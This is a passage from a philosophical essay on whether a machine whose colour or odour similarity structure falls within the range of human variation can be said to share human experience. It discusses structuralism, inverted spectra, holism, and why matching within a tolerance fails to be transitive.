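Fink and colleagues list further differences and refer to the philosopher C. L. Hardin for details. People's visual cortices differ in size and wiring, and people disagree about which shades are unique hues, such as a green with no trace of blue or yellow. In the hue-scaling data, the difference between two people's placements of the same hue had a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, more than a fifth of the way from red to blue. Naming habits may explain part of that difference.

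If such differences extend to experience, premise 2 is false. The human range would then measure how much people's experiences differ, not how much their structures can differ while their experiences stay the same. Similarly, the spread of heights in a town does not show how much two people can differ in height and still be equally tall.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that a shift changes which objects produce an experience, but not which experiences people have. Jack may see pure green in one paint sample and Jill in the next, but both know what pure green looks like. The reply works best if one person's whole hue circle is rotated relative to the other's. A rotation of 14 degrees would leave the angle between any two hues unchanged, so the two dissimilarity matrices would correlate at 1.

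People's color experiences seem to differ within narrow ranges of hue rather than by a uniform rotation of the whole hue circle. These deviations stretch some parts of the circle and compress others, so the structures of their experiences differ too. A uniform rotation would create another problem, because most objects would look slightly different to two people, but comparing their similarity matrices would show no difference.

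### What representationalists can reply

Block uses shifted spectra to argue against representationalism, the view that the character of an experience is what it represents, such as a tomato's being red. Suppose a paint sample looks pure green to Jill and slightly bluish to Jack. On this view, their experiences represent the sample as having different colours, so if it has only one exact colour, at most one of them is right. Block thinks we should be reluctant to accept a theory that implies that men and women, or the young and the old, cannot all see colours correctly.

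Representationalists place colours in the world. Polger quotes one of them, Michael Tye, who argues that the qualities we are aware of when we look around belong to surfaces and not to our experiences, because otherwise ordinary vision would be in massive error.

A representationalist could answer Block by describing the experiences less finely. Jack and Jill both see the sample as green, and it is green, so both are right. In this sense they would share the experience of green because they agree about the sample, however much their ratings of its similarity to other colours differed. A machine that represented the sample as green would share it too, even if its similarity structure lay far outside the human range.

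The answer also leaves open whether green looks the same to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* distinguishes the quality someone experiences, such as a colour, from what it is like for that person to experience it. Jack and Jill might experience the same colour even though what it is like to experience it differs between them. Here, "experiential character" means what it is like to experience the quality.

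Another possible answer is that either Jack or Jill is slightly wrong about the exact shade, even if nobody can ever find out which. This keeps representationalism consistent, but it concedes that their experiences differ.

In *Content, Character, and Color II*, Sydney Shoemaker assumes that two people's colour experiences could be fully inverted relative to each other, so that red things look to Jack the way green things look to Jill. He also assumes that both could still perceive colours equally well. He argues that this possibility rules out standard representationalism but requires another version of it, in which an experience represents both an object's colour and an appearance that the object has for a certain kind of perceiver. Jack and Jill can then both be right about a tomato even though it looks different to each of them.

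On Shoemaker's position, the error that troubles Block doesn't arise, but equally good perceivers may have quite different experiences, which counts against premise 2. The position also casts doubt on premise 1, because if an inversion preserved every similarity, Jack and Jill would have identical structures and red would still look different to them.

Lyre replies that real colours cannot swap places so neatly. People can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and red can become more saturated than yellow, so an inversion would disturb the structure. Colour is also tied to the other senses, since dark objects absorb heat better than light ones. Given these facts, a structuralist can reasonably deny that people's colours are in fact inverted. Lyre admits that he cannot rule out inversion as a metaphysical possibility, which is all that Shoemaker assumes. The reply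 also does not answer Block, whose shifts are small enough to occur among ordinary people.

### One difference changes every colour

Premise 2 also conflicts with premise 1, because Lyre holds that a change to one experience changes the others, a view called holism. Lyre compares the structure to an elastic web, in which adding or removing a single strand can shift large parts or all of it.

The four colours from the first section show how far one difference can spread. The table lists each colour's distance from the other three for A and B.

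| Colour | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (from orange, green, blue) | 1, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Orange (from red, green, blue) | 1, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Green (from red, orange, blue) | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 3 |
| Blue (from red, orange, green) | 5, 6, 3 | 6, 5, 3 |

A holist would say that A and B do not share even the experience of green, although its three distances are the same for both. Green is 4 from orange in both structures, but orange is 1 from red for A and 2 from red for B, so the holist counts orange as a different experience for the two people. Green is then related to different experiences, which makes it different too.

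Fink and colleagues and Lyre accept consequences of this kind. They say that people with red-green colour blindness experience all colours differently from other people, including blues and yellows. Lyre gives a similar example from hearing, where people lose the highest pitches as they age, and a tone that once sounded merely high becomes one of the highest they can hear. They rarely notice, because the whole web of relations between tones has shifted. On the strictest reading, even a note in the middle of the range would no longer give a person the same experience it did when they were younger.

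On that reading, two people share an experience only if their structures are identical. The human range is made up of differences in structure, so every difference within it is also a difference in experience. If premise 1 is true, then premise 2 is false, whatever the facts about people's eyes.

The philosopher Keith Allen, whose IAI article was mentioned earlier, raised this objection in 2025 against the claim that people see the same colours. He was responding to research by Kawakita and colleagues, which press coverage had described as the strongest evidence yet for that claim. Allen takes their hypothesis to be that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences and people with different structures have different ones. But a single difference changes the relations throughout a structure, so on this hypothesis someone who sees red differently from you also sees every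 other colour differently.

The second half of the hypothesis is the difficult one for the proposal because, if it is applied strictly, even the correlation of 0.88 between two groups with typical vision would count as evidence that their experiences differ, unless noise fully explained why the correlation was below 1.

The article also says that colours could look different to two people even if the structures of their colour experiences were the same. A strict structuralist would reject this, because on that view experiences can differ only in structure. This possibility is another version of the inverted spectrum, and so an objection to premise 1.

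Fink and colleagues know that critics have made a similar complaint about language. If the meaning of every word depended on the meanings of all the others, two people with slightly different vocabularies could never mean the same thing. Fink and colleagues think this complaint doesn't count against holism about experience, because they expect people's experiences to vary.

Fink and colleagues may be right for their own purposes. Researchers can study the brain basis of colour even if people who agree that a tomato is red experience it differently. They recommend mapping each person's possible experiences before looking for the brain activity that goes with any one of them, and recording how people differ before pooling their data. This solution is harder to reconcile with using human variation as a threshold for similar experience, which relies on people sharing experiences despite their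 differences.

### Similarity in place of sameness

One way to keep the proposal is to require similar experiences instead of identical ones. Even if no two people experience red in exactly the same way, their experiences may still be alike, and a machine's experience might be as similar to theirs as theirs are to each other. Philosophers debated the same move for meaning in the 1990s.

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's possible activity, with similar concepts lying close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that two people's concepts can occupy similar positions only if they lie in the same space, which must have the same dimensions for both people. One must therefore first know when a dimension in one mind is identical to a dimension in another. Churchland's account of similarity would then depend on the notion of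 identity it was supposed to replace. Chalmers's example in which red and blue have the same coordinates raises the same problem.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered the challenge by comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns' positions. They correlated the distances in one network with those in another, as RSA does. The two networks can therefore have different dimensions, or a different number of dimensions.

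Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three formats gave the measured light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity. The fourth numbered the samples from 1 to 627. Because the samples were ordered by colour, the numbers carried some information about the categories, but the distances between them were almost unrelated to those in the other formats.

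After training, Laakso and Cottrell compared the networks' hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same format, above 0.8 across the three wavelength formats, and somewhat lower between these and the numbered format. In a second experiment, which used networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, those trained on the same format correlated at about 0.93, but those trained on wavelengths correlated at only about 0.3 with those trained on numbers. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation mostly to shorter training.

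These results show that systems with different inputs and different numbers of units can develop similar structures. However, part of the agreement probably comes from the shared labels, because a network that learns to give all reds the same label tends to place them close together, whatever the input format. The high correlations may therefore reflect these broad groups more than the finer relations within them.

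Churchland described the work in 1998 as "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, arguing that Churchland confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are the activity levels of neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties such as how red something is. On their view, showing that two networks have similar patterns of activity does not show that those patterns mean similar things.

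This objection has less force against a structuralist about experience. Meaning seems to involve a link to something outside the network, so two networks could have identical distances between their patterns and still be about different things. But structuralists hold that if two complete structures of experience match, they do not differ in character. Laakso and Cottrell's method therefore answers the challenge about dimensions better for experience than for meaning. The method assumes that researchers know which pattern in one network corresponds to which in the other, but they can match the patterns by the colour sample that produced them. This requires the same samples, not the same experiences, and unsupervised alignment does not require even the same samples.

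Fodor and Lepore's other objection is harder to avoid. Identical things are the same in every respect, but similar things are alike in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, even though it resembles a real one. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one, even though the difference is important.

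When 28 odours are compared in pairs, each odour appears in only 7 per cent of the pairs. A machine's similarity judgements could therefore match a person's exactly on all the other pairs and still place smoke among the flowers instead of the burnt smells. The two similarity structures might correlate highly, but the correlation would mislead anyone who wanted to know what smoke is like for the machine.

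The degree of similarity also depends on how it is measured. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the research literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing neural activity, of which RSA is only one. A change of method could reverse which of two machines ranks as more similar to people, and structuralism does not specify which method tracks similarity of experience.

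Similarity still supports a weaker conclusion, that the machine's experiences resemble people's about as closely as people's experiences resemble one another. This conclusion does not need premise 2, because it does not imply that people share experiences. If such resemblance counts as sharing to a degree, then a machine just outside the human range shares human experience slightly less than one just inside it. The human range would then be a useful standard of comparison, but it would not mark where sharing begins.

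### From people to machines

Premise 3 concerns a difference between two people that leaves their experiences the same, assuming for now that such differences exist. Besides giving similar ratings, people have similar receptors and brains, develop in similar ways and share ancestors. When two people's colour ratings nearly match, these other similarities give an independent reason to think that colours look much the same to both of them. A machine may match people's ratings equally well without sharing any of these similarities.

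An example with invented numbers shows how much the background can matter. It assumes that the machines have experiences, and gives the chance that these experiences are like human ones in character, before and after the machines pass the test.

| | Before the test | Chance of passing if shared | Chance of passing if not shared | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 90% | 80% | 20% | 97% |
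| Machine that learned from its own sensors | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Machine that learned from human text | 20% | 95% | 90% | 21% |

The first two rows differ only in the starting point, so the same result leaves much more doubt about the machine. The third row adds a different problem, because a model trained on human text can learn that orange is close to red from what people have written. The structure of colour names resembles that of the colours themselves, so text can supply much of what such a model needs to pass. It would probably pass whatever its own experiences were like, so the pass is almost no evidence that it shares the human experience.

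Allen argues that language models can reproduce human ratings of colour similarity but need not have conscious colour experiences. Even if a model did have them, its ratings might describe how colours look to people rather than to the model. Someone colour-blind from birth could memorise a table of typical ratings and repeat it perfectly. Their answers would fall within the typical range, but colours would not look to them the way the table suggests.

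A structuralist can reply that if only structure matters, its origin is irrelevant. Lyre argues that different physical systems can realise the same structure of experience, as long as they share the causally relevant relations. He compares this to oscillation, where one equation describes a pendulum, a spring and an electrical circuit because the relevant quantities change in the same way, even though the systems have little in common physically. By this reasoning, ancestry and receptors matter only because they tend to produce similar structures, and a machine that acquired the structure in another way would have experiences of the same character. Laakso and Cottrell's networks show on a small scale that similar structures can arise from different inputs.

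This reply supports premise 3 only in part. If structure fixes character, then a machine with exactly B's structure shares with A whatever B shares with A. But a machine can also pass with a structure that no person has. Structuralism does not imply that two differences of equal size have the same effect on experience, so the reply covers only machines whose structures a person could have.

The reply also depends on measuring the right structure. According to Lyre's theory, patterns in the brain mirror the structure of experience, so a structuralist should look inside a machine as well as at its answers. But a machine has many internal structures. Fink and colleagues point out that brains do too, and that most have no bearing on experience. For example, a person's neurons can be compared by mass, but the resulting pattern of similarities and differences has nothing to do with how anything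 looks. In people, researchers can search for brain activity that mirrors reported similarities. But if a machine's reports may only repeat what people say, researchers cannot use them to decide which of its layers to examine.

Even a close match between a layer and human data would not settle whether the machine shares the experience. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers using representational similarity analysis (RSA) can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism when comparing complex systems such as brains and deep networks. On Lyre's structuralist account, a machine would need to share the relations that play a causal role in people, and similar distances between activity patterns may not show that it does.

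Lyre does not think a match alone is enough for representation. A pattern in someone's brain might happen to match the layout of a crater on the moon, but it would not represent the crater unless the person had some causal connection with it and made use of the resemblance. He applies these conditions to his own theory as well. They do not require biological ancestry, so a robot that uses a camera to sort fruit by colour might meet them. A model whose only information about colours comes from words has a much less direct connection to them, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

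Another risk is comparing too little of the structure. Chalmers suggests that an arrangement of sounds might have the same structure as a visual experience of colours. A machine with a perfectly human colour matrix might then experience something more like sound. This is hard to take seriously between two people, because their eyes and brains are similar, but it is a real question for a machine. Some structuralists answer that the difference between seeing and hearing is also a matter of structure. If so, the comparison has to include how colours relate to shapes, sounds and warmth. Lyre holds that the senses influence one another only weakly in most people, so one can usually study each sense separately, but nobody knows whether the same would be true of a machine.

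### What a failure means

A machine that fails the test may still have experiences, and its failure may not show that they differ from human ones. A language model might rate colours badly because it misreads their codes, and a network might fail because researchers compared the wrong layer. The test assumes that the measured structure is the structure of the machine's experience, and this assumption can be wrong whether the machine passes or fails.

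Even an accurately measured difference in structure implies a difference in character only if different structures always bring different characters. This premise is stronger than the claim that structure fixes character, which implies only that the same structure always brings the same character. Lyre's version of structuralism does imply the stronger premise, because it identifies each experience by its place in the structure. But on that version, the machines that pass also have experiences of a different character from A's, unless their structures are identical to A's.

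Even if a machine's structure lies far outside the human range and its experiences are unlike ours, they may still be experiences of colour. Colour-blind people fall outside the typical range, and nobody concludes that they see no colours. Fink and colleagues also mention evidence that some people have a fourth type of cone and pick out more unique hues than others do. If these people distinguish shades that others cannot, they could fail a test based on typical vision because their colour experience is richer. A robot with six kinds of colour sensor could fail for the same reason.

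## Whether a tolerance can define sameness of experience

Sameness is transitive, so if A's experience of red has the same character as B's, and B's has the same character as C's, then A's has the same character as C's. Being within a tolerance is not transitive, because differences that each fall within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it. So even if people within the human range have the same experiences, a rule that treats structures as the same whenever they are close enough will contradict itself.

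This already happens with the four colours. Suppose two structures match if they correlate at 0.75 or more. A matches both B (0.93) and C (0.76), but B and C correlate at only 0.72. If matching meant having the same experience, A's experience would be the same as both B's and C's, but B's and C's would differ from each other.

### How far apart two matches can be

If we picture each standardised matrix as an arrow from a common centre, the correlation between two matrices is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. Two matrices that each correlate at 0.70 with a third can therefore be up to 91.1 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.02. In general, if two matrices each correlate at r with a third, the lowest possible correlation between them is 2r² − 1.

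| Correlation of each with the third | Lowest possible correlation with each other |
|---|---|
| 0.53 | −0.44 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

A stricter limit narrows the gap, but only a limit of 1 closes it.

Suppose the limit is 0.70 and one unusual person correlates at 0.70 with the shared structure. A machine that correlates at 0.70 with this person could, in the worst case, correlate at −0.02 with the shared structure, so it would match one person and resemble hardly anyone else. If the machine's differences from this person were unrelated to what makes the person unusual, it would correlate with the shared structure at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, which is still well below the limit.

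Measuring every machine against the group average instead of against individuals does not avoid the problem, even though each machine is then either inside or outside the range. Two machines on opposite edges of the range would both count as sharing human experience, and so as sharing it with each other. With the pass mark of 0.93 for hue, two such machines might correlate at only 0.73, although two typical people correlate at 0.87. A machine at 0.931 and an almost identical one at 0.929 would also fall on different sides of the line.

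### Goodman's rule

Philosophers met the same difficulty with shades of colour. Someone may be unable to tell a first paint chip from a second, or the second from a third, and still see that the first and third differ. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Nelson Goodman proposed that two qualities are identical only if they match exactly the same things. This relation is transitive, because if the first and second qualities match the same things, and the second and third do too, then so do the first and third.

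With a limit of 0.75, the rule gives odd results for the four-colour example. The machine correlates at 0.87 with A, 0.90 with B and 0.64 with C. B and the machine both match A, B and the machine, but not C, so they count as the same. A matches C as well, so A and B count as different, even though they are the closest pair. Adding a person who matched B but not the machine would make B and the machine count as different too.

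Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, describes an objection to Goodman's rule by Michael Dummett, who imagined an observer whose vision is so coarse that it can distinguish only four positions. In Graff's more detailed version, the observer can tell the positions of two clock hands apart only if they are more than 90 degrees apart. We would expect this observer to see only a few different positions, but Goodman's rule implies that there are infinitely many. For any two hands, however close, a third could lie within 90 degrees of one and just over 90 degrees from the other, so it would match only the first. Similarly, if we consider all possible similarity structures, any two that differ at all will differ in what they match. The rule restores transitivity by removing the tolerance, which brings back the strict structuralism on which hardly anyone shares an experience.

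### Sorting structures into groups

Another approach keeps the tolerance but counts some matching experiences as different. Timothy Williamson developed it in the chapter *Logics of Phenomenal Character* of his book *Identity and Discrimination* (1990). He treats matching as necessary but not sufficient for two experiences to have the same character. He sorts experiences into groups whose members all match one another, such that no two groups can be merged without including a pair that doesn't match.

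More than one sorting can meet this condition. In the four-colour example, one sorting groups A, B and the machine together and leaves C alone, and another pairs A with C and B with the machine. Williamson leaves open whether one sorting is correct and we don't know which, or whether there is no fact of the matter. If there is no fact, only what holds on every sorting is definite. B and the machine would then definitely share an experience, but it would be indeterminate whether A shares theirs or C's.

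De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, also consider the opposite method, which treats matching as sufficient for sameness and merges everything that a chain of matches connects. This gives a single answer, but it would leave only one colour, because chains of matching shades connect orange to yellow and eventually every colour to every other. In our example, A links everybody, so the machine would count as sharing C's experience despite a correlation of 0.64.

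De Clercq and Horsten's own proposal allows both kinds of change and chooses the sorting that reverses the fewest of the original verdicts. Here the best sorting puts C alone, because that reverses only one verdict, that A matches C, while the alternative sorting and merging everyone each reverse two. In larger examples, the best sorting may separate some pairs that match and unite others that don't.

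Counting reversals usually leaves fewer sortings to choose from, but it is hard to see why the sorting with the fewest reversals should be the true one. De Clercq and Horsten compare the problem to biological classification, where the ability to interbreed is not transitive either. Biologists can choose a simple taxonomy for convenience, but convenience is no reason to believe that red looks the same to A and the machine and different to C.

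### Doing without groups

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, faced a similar problem in economics. Economists usually assumed that indifference is transitive, so that a person's options fall into classes of equally good ones. Luce's counterexample is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 399 cups between these two, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

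Luce accepted that indifference is not transitive and gave up equivalence classes. He proposed a structure called a semiorder, in which each option has a position on a scale. A person prefers one option to another only if the two are far enough apart, so indifference means only that they are close.

The same idea applies to similarity structures that differ along one dimension, such as the width of a listener's pitch helix. With a tolerance of 4 units, a listener whose helix is 7 units wide matches listeners whose helices are 4 and 10 units wide, but those two do not match each other. These results are contradictory only if matching means being the same.

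Whole structures usually differ along more than one dimension. On a line, if three people all match someone in the middle, at least two of them must be on the same side, and those two will match each other. This need not hold in more dimensions. For the 28 odours, two people correlate at about 0.53, and each correlates at about 0.73 with the shared structure. If the limit for a match were 0.60, a machine with exactly the shared structure would match every typical person, but no two of those people would match each other. If a match meant a shared experience, these people would all share theirs with the machine but not with one another.

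### Whether looking the same is transitive

Delia Graff Fara, who wrote the thesis cited above as Delia Graff, denied that shades of colour pose the problem. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), she argues that looking the same is transitive. If it were not, a row of patches could run from red to orange with each patch looking the same as the next. We would then have to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too, because it would imply that the orange patch looks red.

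Her thesis explains how neighbouring patches could look slightly different to someone who judges them to be the same. Similarly, a friend's hair may look different today even though we notice only after she tells us that she has lightened it. A patch may also look different beside one neighbour than beside the other, which would break the chain.

Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply that the truism can survive without transitivity. Three patches may all look red even though the first and third look different from each other. In that case, no patch that looks red looks the same as one that doesn't. De Clercq and Horsten, in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, defend Crispin Wright's argument that if our powers of discrimination are finite, unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one.

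The proposal about machines gains little whichever side is right. Fara preserves transitivity by supposing that there is an unnoticed difference somewhere in the chain. With similarity structures, the differences have already been measured. A and B correlate at 0.93 rather than 1, and applying the tolerance means disregarding that gap. If Fara is right that looking the same is transitive, then it cannot consist in being within a tolerance, which is not transitive.

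A bolder defence is to deny that sameness of character is transitive. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, draws this conclusion from rows of colour patches like Fara's. Morrison (2013), in *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, explains how looking exactly the same colour could fail to be transitive. It would have to be transitive if each paint chip looked a certain colour on its own, and two chips looked the same because those colours were the same. Morrison instead treats the relations between colours as basic. On his view, a chip looks charcoal grey because it looks the same as some things, whiter than others and blacker than others. A person's experience can represent such relations even when they are inconsistent, so looking the same need not be transitive.

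Structuralists also treat relations as basic, but this answer does not seem to help them. Morrison's relations hold between the colours that one person sees, while the proposal compares the structures of different people. Each person has one structure, which plays the same role as the number on the shoe. If that structure determines the character of the person's experiences, sameness of character between people has to be transitive.

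### What a defender of the threshold can do

A defender could treat a match as evidence of sameness, not its definition. Evidence can weaken along a chain of matches without contradiction. If each match has a 90 per cent chance of reflecting real sameness, the chance that two in a row both do is at least 80 per cent, but the chance that ten in a row all do could be as low as zero. A direct comparison can also outweigh the chain, as the correlation of 0.72 between B and C might.

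Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, regards failures of transitivity in judgements of very fine differences as irregularities of the kind found in any very fine measurement, for which there are standard adjustments. That is plausible when the failures come from error. But a tolerance would fail to be transitive even if every correlation were measured exactly.

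Anyone who treats a match as evidence must also say what it is evidence for. A strict structuralist equates sameness of experience with sameness of structure, so a precisely measured correlation of 0.93 is evidence against sameness. Treating the match as evidence of sameness suits someone who thinks that small structural differences leave the character of an experience unchanged, but that person must say at what point larger differences change it. Researchers can report the strength of the evidence without a cut-off, but they need one to declare that a machine has passed.

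The graded alternative reports how similar two structures are, in units of human variation, rather than whether they are the same. One unit could be the angle between two typical people, which is 29.5 degrees for the full circle of hues and 58 degrees for the 28 odours. A machine that correlates with a typical person at 0.80, an angle of 36.9 degrees, would then be 1.25 units from that person for hue and 0.64 units for smell. GPT-4 has an estimated correlation of 0.79 with the shared colour structure, which would put it about 1.4 units from a typical person if the figures for hue applied to the 93 colours.

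Angles also let researchers calculate how much closeness can be lost from one comparison to the next, even though being within a tolerance is not transitive. If a machine is one unit from A and A is one unit from C, the machine is at most two units from C.

This alternative needs no cut-off, but it can only measure how close a machine comes to sharing an experience, not establish that it does. Morrison objects to the similar claim that paint chips only ever look roughly the same, because different parts of an evenly painted wall seem to look exactly the same. The objection has less force here, since nobody has compared two people's experiences side by side and seen that they were exactly alike. A more serious problem is that the unit depends on the reference population and the choice of items. A single number also doesn't show the respects in which two structures differ. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability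 and sameness of appearance*, suggests describing these respects directly, so that if something appears blue in two experiences, they share their character to that extent. Sharing of this kind is transitive, but it requires a boundary for what counts as appearing blue.

A third option is to sort people into groups only where the data show a gap. In Kawakita and colleagues' examples, typical groups correlated at 0.88 with each other, colour-blind groups at 0.91, and typical groups with colour-blind groups at only 0.66. Any limit between 0.66 and 0.88 sorts these groups in the same way, and no chain of matches links a typical group to a colour-blind one. This method yields no groups where people vary continuously, and researchers still have to decide how wide a gap must be to count.

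Machines are also likely to fill the gaps between groups of people. Those gaps may exist because human eyes come in a few main types, but engineers can build machines with almost any structure in between. If the structures of the typical and colour-blind groups correlate at 0.66, a structure halfway between them would correlate at 0.91 with each. A machine with that structure would match both groups at any of those limits, and so would link them.

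Finally, a defender of a tolerance could accept that its boundary is vague. A heap of sand seems to remain a heap after losing one grain but not after losing nearly all of them, and we still use the word "heap" for clear cases. "Sharing the human experience of red" might likewise have clear cases at both ends and no sharp line between them. Graff's solution for words like "heap" is that their application shifts with context, so that in any one context they apply to both or neither of two things that are relevantly similar. She does not extend this solution to "looks the same", because she thinks two things that differ even slightly in how they look do not look the same. A defender who relies on vagueness must therefore hold that sharing an experience is more like being a heap than like looking the same. Even without an exact cut-off, someone still has to say which structures are clearly close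 enough, and the spread of human differences does not settle that.
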